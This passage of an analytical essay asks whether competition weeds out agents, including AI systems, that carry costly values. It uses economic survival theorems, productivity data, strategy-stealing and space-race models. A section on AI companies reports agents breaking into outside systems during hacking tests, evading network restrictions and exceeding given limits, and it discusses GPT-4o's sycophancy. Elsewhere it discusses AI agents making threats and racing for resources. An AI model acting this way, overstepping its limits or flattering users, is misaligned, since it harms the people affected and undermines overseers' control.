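Economists have more exact results for people who trade assets. Maximising expected wealth can ruin a trader, as a simple bet shows. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and pays even odds, a gambler maximises expected wealth by staking everything on heads every time, but will almost certainly go broke. L would bet this way if its one quantity were expected money. Staking a fifth of one's wealth each time makes it grow fastest in the long run. Sandroni (2000) recounts in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that Blume and Easley earlier showed a related result for markets. If everyone saves by the same rule, the traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their results end up with all the wealth.

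Sandroni then let traders choose how much to save, in an economy where some of them have correct expectations. Among equally patient traders, only those who predict correctly survive in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any Pareto-optimal outcome, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In such outcomes, survival depends only on a trader's patience and beliefs.

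One can see why in the case of a coin tossed again and again. Let β be a trader's discount factor, which measures how much the trader values consumption next year compared with now. Let p be the true chance of heads and q the chance the trader believes in. Each trader has a survival index:

index = ln β − D

D = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

D is zero for correct beliefs and grows with the error. After any sequence of tosses, each trader places some value on a little extra consumption. In a Pareto-optimal outcome, these values must be equal across traders once each is multiplied by a fixed weight for that trader, by β for every year that has passed, and by the probability the trader gave that sequence. If trader A has a higher index than trader B, the product of patience and probability shrinks faster for B than for A. To keep the weighted values equal, the value B places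 on extra consumption must grow without limit, which happens only if B's consumption falls towards zero. Traders' tastes affect only how quickly B's share falls.

For a fair coin, a trader who believes the chance of heads is 60% has a D of 0.020. A discount factor of 0.97 could offset this error against a rival with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95. A trader who believes the chance is 51% has a D of only 0.0002, because D grows roughly as the square of the error. If two equally patient traders have logarithmic utility, the difference between their indexes works like s in the two-type equation. Against an equally patient trader with correct beliefs, the trader who believes in 51% would therefore take about 23,000 tosses to fall from half the wealth to 1%.

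In this setting, R's love of honesty is harmless if it affects only what R enjoys. It hurts R if checking values leaves less time to make predictions, or if R spends money on its values that L would have saved. If R gave away 3% of its wealth each year and L gave away nothing, R's share of their combined wealth would fall from half to 1% in about 150 years. This restraint cost is much larger than any disadvantage from a forecast that is one percentage point off.

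Blume and Easley found that, among traders who learn by Bayes' rule and whose theories include the true one, selection favors those with fewer parameters to learn. By a standard result in statistics, a learner with one unnecessary parameter typically falls behind by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of observations, or about 100 after 10,000 observations. But these parameters belong to a theory of how the world behaves, while R's code describes what R wants, so R can use the same theory of prices as L and learn just as fast.

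All this assumes complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. It also assumes that total resources stay within bounds and that each trader is desperate to avoid consuming nothing, which rules out gamblers who stake everything. In incomplete markets, optimists can push up the price of an asset so far that accurate traders sensibly spend more and save less, and are then driven out of the market. What traders want can also affect who survives. AI developers compete in incomplete markets, since they can't insure against the risk that a rival discovers a better algorithm, so the theorem is more of a benchmark than a forecast for them.

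### How much inefficiency factories survive

Real firms survive with disadvantages far larger than R's. Economists measure a plant's efficiency by its total factor productivity, which is its output relative to its combined inputs of labour, equipment and materials. Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio is more than five to one.

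The less productive American plant makes 48% less than the other with the same inputs. That gap is ten times as large as a 4.8% overhead and about 600,000 times as large as the overhead of storing R's code. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, and output falls in proportion to the overhead, a permanent 1% overhead would move a plant from the 50th percentile of its industry to the 48th, and 4.8% would move it to the 42nd, while storing the code would not change its percentile. If scoring a plan took as much computation as producing it, R's overhead would be 50%, which would move the plant below the 1st percentile.

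Newer figures don't suggest that competition has narrowed these gaps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project*, produced with the Census Bureau, covers 86 manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. It compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles, which are closer together than the percentiles Syverson compared.

| Average ratio, 75th to 25th percentile | 1987 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
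| Total factor productivity | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| Output per hour worked | 2.34 | 2.60 |

The gap varies a good deal between industries. In 2021 the ratio for total factor productivity was 1.80 in beverages and 1.31 in vehicle bodies and trailers. A plant with a fairly small handicap would therefore fall further down the ranking in vehicle bodies and trailers than in beverages.

More productive plants are more likely to survive, which Syverson calls a robust finding in almost every country, period and industry studied. Productivity differences between plants also fade. When economists predict a plant's productivity from its previous year's figure, the coefficient is usually between 0.6 and 0.8, so after five years a typical gap has shrunk to between 8% and 33% of its original size.

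The comparison is less favourable to R than the raw gaps suggest, because the gaps fade and R's overhead might not. Adding up the 90–10 gap over the years in which it fades gives a total disadvantage of 1.6 to 3.3 in logarithms. A permanent 4.8% overhead would reach that total in about 33 to 66 years. The overhead from storing R's code would take two to four million years to reach it.

Some of the measured gap comes from things other than inefficiency. Total factor productivity is the output that measured inputs don't explain, so it includes data errors and differences in workers' skill. Most surveys also record revenue rather than the number of goods made, so a plant can look productive because it has little competition and charges high prices. But revenue can also understate differences in efficiency, because efficient plants often charge less. Measures based on physical quantities show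 even wider gaps.

Distance and habit protect some weak plants from competition. Wet concrete can't be trucked across a country, but a customer can buy an AI model's answers from the other side of the world and may be able to switch suppliers in an afternoon. Competition could therefore hurt weak firms more in AI than in manufacturing. But American firms in general seem to have become less sensitive to differences in productivity. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that differences in the shocks that hit businesses had grown, while employment responded less to productivity than before. An earlier version from 2018 put the response of young high-tech firms after 2000 at one half to two thirds of its 1990s peak, depending on whether only manufacturers are counted. With a weaker response, a given overhead produces a smaller s.

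### Pledges and pauses at AI companies

The best-known evidence of competitive pressure on AI developers is Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, until version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

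The condition makes sense if a pause hurts a company most when its rivals are close. A developer three months ahead can stop for two weeks and keep its lead, but one that is level with its rival will fall behind. If that rival is less careful, the pause may not make anyone safer.

But a few months later, developers did pause some training. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable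 models after another agent got around its network restrictions. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that any voluntary loss puts a company out of business. Two weeks is 3.8% of a year, which is close to R's checking overhead and about 48,000 times its storage overhead. But the companies may have acted partly to avoid lawsuits, new laws and further attacks, so we can't attribute the whole loss to their values. A few months is also too short to show whether a more careful company loses its place in the market.

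In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Neither company made a similar commitment to slow down alone, which is roughly what one would expect if competition discourages restraint that rivals don't share.

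All of these are restraint costs. Dropping its pledge didn't free any memory in Anthropic's Claude models or make them run faster. The episodes show that competition can change conduct, but they give no reason to think it would remove values because of the memory or computation they take up. They still matter for R, because if its developer gives up a costly rule under pressure, it may also train R to ignore that rule.

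### When other people pay for the values

So far R's values have only reduced its income, but some people prefer to deal with an honest agent. Let h be the overhead, r the restraint cost, and g everything the firm gains because others value its conduct, with all three measured as shares of revenue:

net cost = h + r − g

If g is larger than h + r, the values earn more than they cost. The café's values cost £412 a week. If it serves 1,000 meals a week and customers pay 42p more per meal because of the animal-welfare code, it is £8 a week better off.

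Some customers may not pay extra for a firm's values. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira tested different labels on coffee in a US grocery chain. Sales of the two most popular coffees rose by almost 10% with a Fair Trade label. Sales of the more expensive one held steady when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%. So whether a value pays for itself can depend on who the buyers are.

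Customers for AI models also pay for some of what R's code asks, since people want accurate and considerate answers. But they sometimes reward the opposite. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but users who tried it in tests appeared to like it. After the release many people complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Honesty had looked like a disadvantage in the tests, but it looked like an advantage a week later, once customers could see how the updated model behaved.

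Staff can reward a firm's values by accepting lower pay or staying longer, and insurers can do so by charging less. Suppose L has a 1% chance each year of causing a £1 billion accident and R has a 0.1% chance (both invented figures). A fair insurance premium would be £9 million lower for R. If R has £100 million in revenue, that saving is 9% of revenue, nearly twice its checking overhead. But an insurer would need good evidence that R was safer, which is hard to collect for accidents that have never happened.

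Regulators can fine firms that lack the values. Under the European Union's AI Act, the largest fines, for banned practices such as harmful manipulation, can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If L broke such a rule every year and each conviction cost it 7%, courts would have to convict it in about two years out of three for the fines to match a 4.8% overhead. One conviction in about 90,000 years would match the cost of storing R's code.

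Customers, insurers and courts mostly respond to what an agent does, because they can't see what it values. L can therefore earn the same rewards as R by behaving well whenever someone might notice, though misjudging when that is could be very expensive. R has an advantage over such an L only where people can verify its values, or where being honest by habit takes less effort than repeatedly working out whether honesty will benefit it.

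## Competing first and acting on values later

Just as L can copy R's good behaviour while anyone is watching, R can copy L's behaviour while competing and act on its own values later, when it spends what it has won. The main reply to the overhead argument is that R can use this policy, called strategy stealing. Even if competition rewards lean behaviour, the reply goes, R does not need a lean goal to behave that way.

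If R postpones acting on its values, it still has to store its code, and somebody still has to instill it. But R can skip most of its checking as well as its restraint, because it doesn't need to score each delivery plan against values it isn't acting on yet. It only has to check now and then whether the time has come to stop competing.

The café's owner could try the same thing by buying the cheaper eggs for ten years and giving the £208,000 saved to a hen sanctuary. For an owner who cares only about how many hens eventually live well, this might be the better plan. But an owner who objects to paying for caged hens at all can't postpone that objection without giving it up. So the reply works better for values about what to do with resources than for values about how to get them.

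### An argument from board games

The term comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, or any two-player game where both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy as if they were playing second. If it called for a square they already held, they could play any other free square. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

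The strategy-stealing argument shows that the first player has some strategy at least as good as the second player's, but it doesn't identify that strategy. Neither player has to watch or copy the other. The argument fails in chess, where having to move can make a player worse off, and in Go when the second player gets bonus points.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, borrowed the term for a claim about the long-run future. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources, and AI systems that don't share human values control 1%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems are, then by symmetry each of the 100 parties can expect 1% of the total:

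humans' expected share = 99 × 1/100 = 99%

The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy AI systems might use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that gains about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the group can decide later how to use it. In the simplest case, an AI that works for humans makes money in the same way as its rival and pays it into a different bank account.

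Jessica Taylor proved the result behind the 99% figure, but only for narrow classes of games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The real world isn't like that, since a war can destroy what both sides wanted. Christiano therefore offers the assumption as a default to hold until someone finds enough ways for it to fail, and he lists eleven himself. He thinks the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to plan around. Some readers of his list came to think the assumption was mostly false.

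One of their objections is that copying comes too late. In a gunfight, it doesn't help to notice that your opponent's strategy was to shoot first. Christiano answers that R doesn't have to see L's move, because it can search for good strategies at the same time as L and by the same method. This answers the objection when both sides know they are in a contest, but not when L strikes before R knows that L exists.

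### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, applied the idea to the settlement of space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to spread through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes from local material and launch them at new targets. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can keep up by expanding almost exactly as the Locusts do, at close to maximum speed, until they reach the farthest galaxies they can, and only then turning resources into good lives.

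Their probes have to carry some extra instructions. A probe needs an AI system, star maps and a great deal of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes). Shulman suggests that instructions about what to do after the race might add one part in a billion, which is a gigabyte for every exabyte. R's code would add far less. Since data storage is itself a small part of a probe that also carries fuel, shielding and machinery, he supposes that the instructions might slow travel by one part in a trillion:

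10^10 light-years × 10^-12 = 0.01 light-years

After a journey of 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would arrive less than four days late. The probes could carry even less if they were only instructed to obey orders sent later, much as an agent can store a pointer instead of a definition.

These inputs are guesses, and the result depends on them more than such tiny numbers suggest. In Shulman's example the civilisations start 10 light-years apart. Let d be that distance, ε the slowdown, and r the distance to a galaxy. The Eudaimonians start up to d closer to the galaxies on their own side, but they lose εr along the way. As long as εr is smaller than d, their share of the galaxies at distance r is:

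share = ½ × (1 − εr ÷ d)

Once εr is larger than d, the Locusts arrive first everywhere. The table applies this to all galaxies within 10 billion light-years, as if galaxies were evenly spread and space were not expanding. The last column adds luck, which we assume typically changes the gap between the two arrivals by 1,000 years.

| Slowdown | Distance behind after 10 billion light-years | Eudaimonians' share without luck | Chance of reaching a distant galaxy first, with luck |
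| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 49.96% | 50% |
| One in a billion | 10 light-years | 12.5% | 49.6% |
| One in a million | 10,000 light-years | Almost none | Almost none |

If chance didn't affect how fast either side travelled, the Eudaimonians would lose most of their half even if they were only one part in a billion slower. Shulman expects luck to outweigh such small differences, because stars are unevenly spaced and probes will run into meteorites and radiation from exploding stars. That seems reasonable for a delay of ten years, but much less reasonable for a delay of 10,000 years.

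In an endless universe, any slowdown, however small, would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. With a slowdown of one in a trillion, this would happen after about 10 trillion light-years. But more distant galaxies recede from us faster, so probes can only ever reach those within some billions of light-years. That is about a thousand times too short a distance for the Locusts to win this way. R's losses under ordinary growth similarly depend on how much room there is to grow.

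The limit also gives the Eudaimonians a natural time to stop racing. Burning the last reachable galaxy wouldn't help anyone get to another one, and they could stop much earlier in places too far behind the frontier to affect it.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that this would work if the Eudaimonians held a large part of the early frontier and were patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else. He added that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

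Shulman is right that a probe needn't get tired of waiting, but his answer makes the plan depend on how well the Eudaimonians can instill an instruction that many generations will carry without using. If 1% of new colonies lost the instruction in each generation, 98% would still have it after two generations, but only 1% would after 460. Carlsmith suggests that an agent which starts to value growth for its own sake may gain a competitive edge, so a long competition could gradually turn the Eudaimonians into Locusts.

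Debating values before launch would also delay the Eudaimonians far more than carrying the instructions would. A four-day meeting would delay them as much as the extra data. A probe travelling near the speed of light covers 10 light-years in about ten years, so if they debated for longer than that before launching, the Locusts would reach their home star first. They therefore have a strong reason to launch probes that wait for orders, and to hold the debate while the probes travel.

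### Goals that are easier to build around

Some strategies are hard for R to copy even in principle. In 2025 Carlsmith added several such cases to Christiano's, and the researcher Jim Buhler has argued for another. Only some of these cases relate to how complicated R's values are.

| Why R can't simply copy its rival | Kind of cost | Would a simpler goal avoid it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can more easily build AI systems around goals that are easy to check | Instilling | Yes |
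| Organisations work better with measurable targets | Instilling and checking | Yes |
| Agents with simple goals can coordinate more easily | Checking and instilling | Yes |
| R has to keep its values from drifting | Instilling | Partly |
| R's morals forbid the winning move | Restraint | No |
| The winning strategy itself does harm | Restraint, with some checking | No |
| R has to protect fragile humans | Restraint | No |
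| R is averse to suffering, so it expands more cautiously | Restraint, with some checking | No |
| The rival wants to burn resources that R wants to use | Restraint | No |

Christiano considers the first of these the most important. If the only very capable machines people could build were ones whose goal was paperclips, building one would be a useful strategy only for people who love paperclips. A milder version of this problem already exists. A program can count the parcels L delivers and reward it automatically, but a person has to judge whether R treated its drivers fairly.

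Organisations have a similar problem. A firm needs only a spreadsheet to pay its sales staff for each sale, but to pay them for honest advice it needs supervisors to listen to their calls. If large groups of people work much better when they chase measurable targets, firms and governments that do so may gain influence at the expense of the rest. Christiano worries less about this than about AI. He thinks institutions are still much weaker than people in the relevant sense, and that focusing only on the short term would tend to correct itself over a very long time.

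Simple goals also make deals easier. If one agent wants paperclips and another wants staples, they can build a joint successor that makes the two in a fixed ratio, and each can easily check the formula. R and another agent with a different 200-kilobyte code would have to negotiate over clauses or set up something like a court. If this friction takes up 10% of everyone else's resources, a coalition of agents with simple goals and 1% of the world's resources would compete as if it had 1.1%. The coalition's advantage can't exceed what the others lose to friction, and Christiano expects agents who want flexible influence to find fairly good ways of governing themselves.

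R may also have to consult people. One critic of Christiano imagines someone playing chess against a superhuman program with help from an equally good one, but insisting on their own ideas about how to win. The player could see the opponent taking better squares and still be unable to do anything about it. Christiano replies that a sensible owner wouldn't insist on their own ideas. They would want the AI to gather whatever resources its rivals find useful and keep them under the owner's control. The owner would then have one thing to check instead of thousands, but it is hard to check because the owner may not be able to tell who is in control.

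Drift is a harder case because an agent that doesn't care what its successors want can save all the resources R uses to pass on its values. But L would care too, so this advantage belongs to agents that are indifferent to their successors' goals, whether their own goals are simple or complex.

### Values that forbid the winning move

An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal is at a disadvantage against one that will do all three. But a rule against doing these things can be simple, so L could have one too. Carlsmith points out that people who say good values can't compete get to choose the rival, and many possible rivals have handicaps of their own.

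R can less easily postpone its concern for harm done while competing. If the most productive workforce turned out to be billions of simulated minds that suffer as they work, L could run them without considering their suffering. R might accept this if its values allowed later happiness to make up for the suffering, but many people's values don't allow that, or only up to a point. Before running the simulations, R would also have to find out whether they suffer.

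Buhler generalises this case by comparing two groups of agents that value happiness, one averse to suffering and the other indifferent to it. If expanding at full speed causes x units of suffering for every 10 units of value, the first group has what he calls a disvalue penalty of x ÷ 10. The second group's penalty is zero, so it has no reason to be careful. Buhler concludes that, other things being equal, the civilisations that expand fastest will care relatively little about suffering.

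Buhler also explains why the first group can't just follow Shulman's advice. It can put off working out how to create happy minds, but it has to prevent wars with other civilisations before it meets them. It also has more to lose if somebody corrupts its values, because a slightly wrong copy of a goal about happiness might produce suffering on a huge scale. These reasons seem to me to establish only the direction of the effect, and Buhler is deeply uncertain about its size. If x is 0.001, the penalty would hardly slow anyone down.

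Human fragility is a different sort of liability for R. An AI system that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and R would have to defend people using resources that its rival could use for growth. Christiano points out a further problem for an agent whose goal is "do what this person wants". The goal is short only because the person fills in the details, so the agent loses most of it if the person dies or somebody manipulates them into wanting something else. Defining its goal by reference to a living person saves R memory, but R then has to guard that person. Machines also have weak points, such as power stations and chip factories, so R could sometimes have the advantage.

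People also care about things other than the distant future. Suppose the AI systems with 1% of the world's resources invest everything in long-run influence, while humans invest a tenth and live on the rest. The AI systems' share of the investment is then:

1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage that a majority could partly win back, for example by taxing savings. It would be worse if humans kept consuming while their rivals reinvested, because the effect of a difference in saving compounds over time.

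Threats may be the hardest strategy to copy. If 1% of agents are willing to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% can't make the same threat believably, because they want the world to survive. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is. Agents with simple or complicated goals can be willing to destroy everything, so this willingness gives L no special advantage.

### Waste that everyone would stop, and waste that somebody wants

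Hanson had studied races through space long before Shulman did. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who send out "seeds" to land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps them. Let N be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. At the frontier, where nearly every oasis is empty, the average number of new colonies per colony is:

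G = N ÷ A

If G were above 1, some colonies could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther and still replace themselves. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1. At that point, colonies at the frontier put all their growth into speed, only one seed from each survives on average, and colonists with other priorities fall behind.

Most of the colonists in such a race might prefer a slower one. A simple contest shows how much they could save. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by using up part of what they own. If player A uses up a and player B uses up b, A ends with:

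(0.5 − a) + a ÷ (a + b)

Each player does best against the other by using up 0.25, half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without a contest, each would have finished with 1, so both have a reason to make a deal.

Locust values remove that reason. Suppose B wants only to expand and doesn't value keeping any of the first galaxy. B uses up its whole 0.5. A could match this, but would finish with only 0.5. A's best response is to use up about 0.21, which wins 29% of the second galaxy and leaves A with 0.59 in total. A knows B's strategy and has the resources to copy it, but doing so would destroy what A is competing for. A can't negotiate either, because B doesn't regard using up its share as waste.

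A paperclip maximiser would be in the same position as A, because it needs matter to make paperclips. So would L, unless its one quantity is growth. Locust values therefore threaten both lean and rich goals, and the trouble they cause R is a restraint cost.

It is unclear how much of the galaxy's resources a real race would burn. One researcher who looked into it first thought that Hanson was probably right, but later estimated about a 30% chance that uncoordinated settlement of the galaxy would waste most of its resources. Hanson's papers don't estimate the fraction lost, which could be less than a millionth if colonists used only the starlight available during the race. His model predicts large quiet regions full of unused resources behind the frontier.

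Extra speed also takes much more energy near the speed of light. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes 3.5 times as much energy and saves about 91 million years on a journey of 10 billion light-years. Reaching 99.99% takes another 3.3 times as much and saves only 9 million years. Arriving 9 million years earlier could still beat a rival to a galaxy, so diminishing returns alone wouldn't end the race, but collisions with dust and the time it takes to extract a star's energy might.

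Selection also needs generations to work. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops, which allow many generations, with long-range settlement, which has few generations and uses limited resources. *Relativistic Colonization* reports Armstrong and Sandberg's argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, where each probe would copy itself and spread to the stars. With only two or three generations, selection would have little chance to favour Locusts, and the Eudaimonians' instructions would be unlikely to get lost. But the first launch would then decide almost everything, which raises the stakes for anyone who wants to think before launching.

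### Whether defenders can hold what they have

R's plan to use the resources it wins later works only if it can keep them. If a settled galaxy is easy to defend, the Eudaimonians can stop racing once they have claimed their share, because the Locusts can't take it. If it is easy to attack, the Eudaimonians must keep building weapons for as long as Locusts exist. An arms treaty wouldn't help if the Locusts liked building weapons.

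Carlsmith reports that people often tell him they are confident that defence has the advantage in space, and he is surprised by their confidence. One critic of his argument puts the probability at perhaps 80%, and concludes that ignoring Locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation:

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 20%

This treats defence as perfect in the first case and useless in the second, and the 80% is one person's judgement about weapons that nobody has designed. The main consideration in favour of defence is distance, because an attacker has to carry everything across interstellar space and slow down at the other end, while the defender can draw on a whole star. Against defence, the same critic mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger one, holding territory would not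 protect the defender.

Shulman suggests that a civilisation with moderately weak defences could use its resources quickly. Ideally it might wait trillions of years, because computers can do more with the same energy when the universe is colder. If it couldn't hold its territory for that long, it would get less out of its resources by using them early, but it would lose much less value than if the Locusts took everything.

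On Earth, attackers may well have the advantage over defenders. Another critic of Christiano thinks that, with present technology, a hostile group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory if it struck first. That estimate is also a guess, but it concerns a much nearer danger than anything in space. Such an attack would be just as likely to defeat R if R's values took up no memory.

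### Coordination and control

When everyone dislikes the waste, the obvious remedy is an agreement. Carlsmith is optimistic that many such agreements will be possible, partly because better technology may help agents make commitments that others can trust. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

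The agreement would have to come early. In a 1998 email, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson warned that if some colonists broke the rules and got ahead, the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If each extra light-year doubled the resources needed, a lead of 40 light-years would multiply them by about a trillion. Police who left after the offenders did would usually be too late, so enforcement would have to start before the launch or travel with the colonists.

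Locusts would reject any such agreement, so the remaining option is prevention. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution. He described a world in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. In one version, uploaded minds replace more and more of their own parts with efficient modules until nobody is left to enjoy the results. Bostrom argued that people could avoid this only by taking control of their own evolution, which would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government.

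Carlsmith agrees that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locust values are concerned, but he finds this frightening. A body that could stop anyone from creating Locusts might also have to limit space travel, population growth, technology and weapons. It would need to foresee new kinds of competition, including competition inside itself, and to keep its own values from drifting without freezing them forever. It might turn out to be a tyranny, or something like an incompetent monopoly that crushes every newcomer, though people tend to imagine the version they would like best.

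One questioner suggested to Carlsmith that a society could ban only locust values and leave everyone else free to differ. Carlsmith replied that locusts worry him most, but that each of the other failures would still need an answer. Real agents are also unlikely to be pure locusts. A firm may value growth for its own sake a little more each year, and a regulator would have to decide when that became illegal.

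Successfully controlling competition could be dangerous if other civilisations exist. People who had kept it in check for a million years might meet aliens who hadn't, and lose to them. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen, but he suspects that life is too rare for anyone else to be within reach.

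## Which goals competition would favour

If nobody controls the competition, R may well lose, but L won't necessarily win. The one quantity L wants could be almost anything, such as paperclips, which do nothing to help it compete, or its own growth. Other agents could value intelligence for its own sake, or have several separate drives, as animals do.

Suppose that selection does act on goals, and that the agent that grows fastest wins.

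| Goal | Easy to store and check? | What the agent gives up by pursuing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paperclips | Yes | The matter it turns into paperclips |
| Growth | Yes | Nothing that would help it grow |
| Intelligence | Easy to store, harder to check | Growth, whenever it thinks more than is useful |
| A bundle of drives | Less so | Growth, whenever a drive misfires |

In theory, competition clearly favours growth as a goal, because an agent that wants only to grow never has to choose between its goal and its ability to compete. Locust values are of this kind. Another goal could do better only if agents that aim directly at growth are bad at achieving it or if other agents treat them worse, both of which can happen.

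### Nick Land's case for intelligence

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that agents with almost any final goal will want to preserve themselves, acquire resources, use them efficiently and find creative solutions. Most writers treat these "Omohundro drives" as means to other ends, but the philosopher Nick Land argues in his essay *Against Orthogonality*, quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land adds that every final value in nature began as an instrumental one that grew excessively, as when an animal that needs sugar comes to like sweetness for itself.

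Land ranks the drive for intelligence above all others. Intelligence improves every other means to an end, including the means of becoming more intelligent, so an agent that pursues it for its own sake should outcompete agents that pursue it only as far as some other goal requires.

Pollack finds the historical claim plausible but doesn't take it as a reason to make intelligence his own goal. He argues that if nature contains no higher purpose, he can choose any goal he likes. This argument is about what people should want, so Land could still be right about who wins.

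But the historical claim doesn't favour intelligence in particular. An animal needs food, warmth, allies and mates, and if useful means tend to become ends, it should acquire many ends. Land needs a further argument to get from many ends to one.

Land's essay *Will-to-Think* alters a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't want anyone killed. Land's pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent, but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks Gandhi must either trust intelligence above everything else or refuse the pill, and that those who refuse will lose. One critic replied that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what preserving his values would mean. Both take time, so a rival who takes the pill at once might get ahead. But the pill might also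 have unforeseen effects that make the rival a worse competitor.

Land also notes that large, independent brains did not appear until a few million years ago. He takes this as a sign that it is very hard to make a mind serve a fixed goal. A simpler explanation is that brains use a lot of energy and a bigger one often wasn't worth having.

If so, an agent can spend too much on intelligence. Let i be the share of its resources that it spends this way, and suppose its growth is proportional to:

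(1 − i) × √i

The first factor is the share of resources left for everything else, and the square root means each extra unit spent on intelligence helps less than the one before. Growth is fastest when i, the share spent on intelligence, is one third. Compared with that maximum, an agent that spends half its resources on intelligence grows 8% more slowly, and one that spends 90% grows 75% more slowly.

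An agent that wanted growth would spend a third of its resources on intelligence. A patient agent that wanted paperclips, or as much intelligence as possible in the end, would do the same, because it would do best to grow first. Only an agent that wanted to be as intelligent as possible now would fall behind. This result depends on intelligence having diminishing returns. If growth were proportional to (1 − i) × i^9, where i is the share spent on intelligence, the best share would be 90%, and valuing intelligence for its own sake would do little harm.

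A defender of Land's view has replied that intelligence is the capacity to think hard when necessary, not the habit of constantly doing so. That seems right, but an agent that thinks only when thinking helps is using intelligence as a means.

### What it takes to keep wanting paperclips

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* draws heavily on Land, though it doesn't predict that intelligent machines will be kind. The essay argues that a paperclip maximiser must do more than translate its goal whenever its understanding of physics changes. It must learn enough to win and defend itself against rivals that aim directly at power. It must also keep wanting paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident, and resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive.

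Every competitor has to learn and defend itself, so those two burdens aren't specific to L. Learning where a goal came from needn't be a burden either. For example, people who learn that evolution gave them a sweet tooth still eat cake. The remaining burdens are the work of translating the goal and the loss from refusing useful changes.

Several readers of the essay thought it was attacking a view that nobody held. They pointed out that people who worry about AI alignment have long said that goals are hard to preserve when an AI's world model changes.

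One reader observed that physics students learn quantum mechanics without changing their taste in art. Another replied that losing belief in an all-powerful God can change a person's goals a great deal. Whether a goal survives a change in beliefs may depend on whether the new theory still contains the thing the goal refers to. Someone who wants to make paperclips can still want that after learning quantum mechanics, but a wish to do God's will is hard to keep after a loss of faith.

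Suppose a change in L's world model meant L had to relearn what counts as a paperclip, and that this took 100 million tokens of training, the amount assumed earlier for instilling values. This would add 0.0005% to the training of a model trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens. Two hundred such changes would add 0.1%.

R also needs translation, and probably more of it than L. If R's code relies on 1,000 concepts, and each has a 1% chance of needing repair when the world model changes, R has to repair ten concepts per change on average. L has one concept, so it has to repair its goal about once in a hundred changes. By this count, translation is a bigger problem for rich goals than for thin ones, although the essay presents it as a problem for thin goals. However, R can use its 990 sound concepts to help interpret the ten doubtful ones. If L's only concept fails, L has much less information to help it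 repair that concept.

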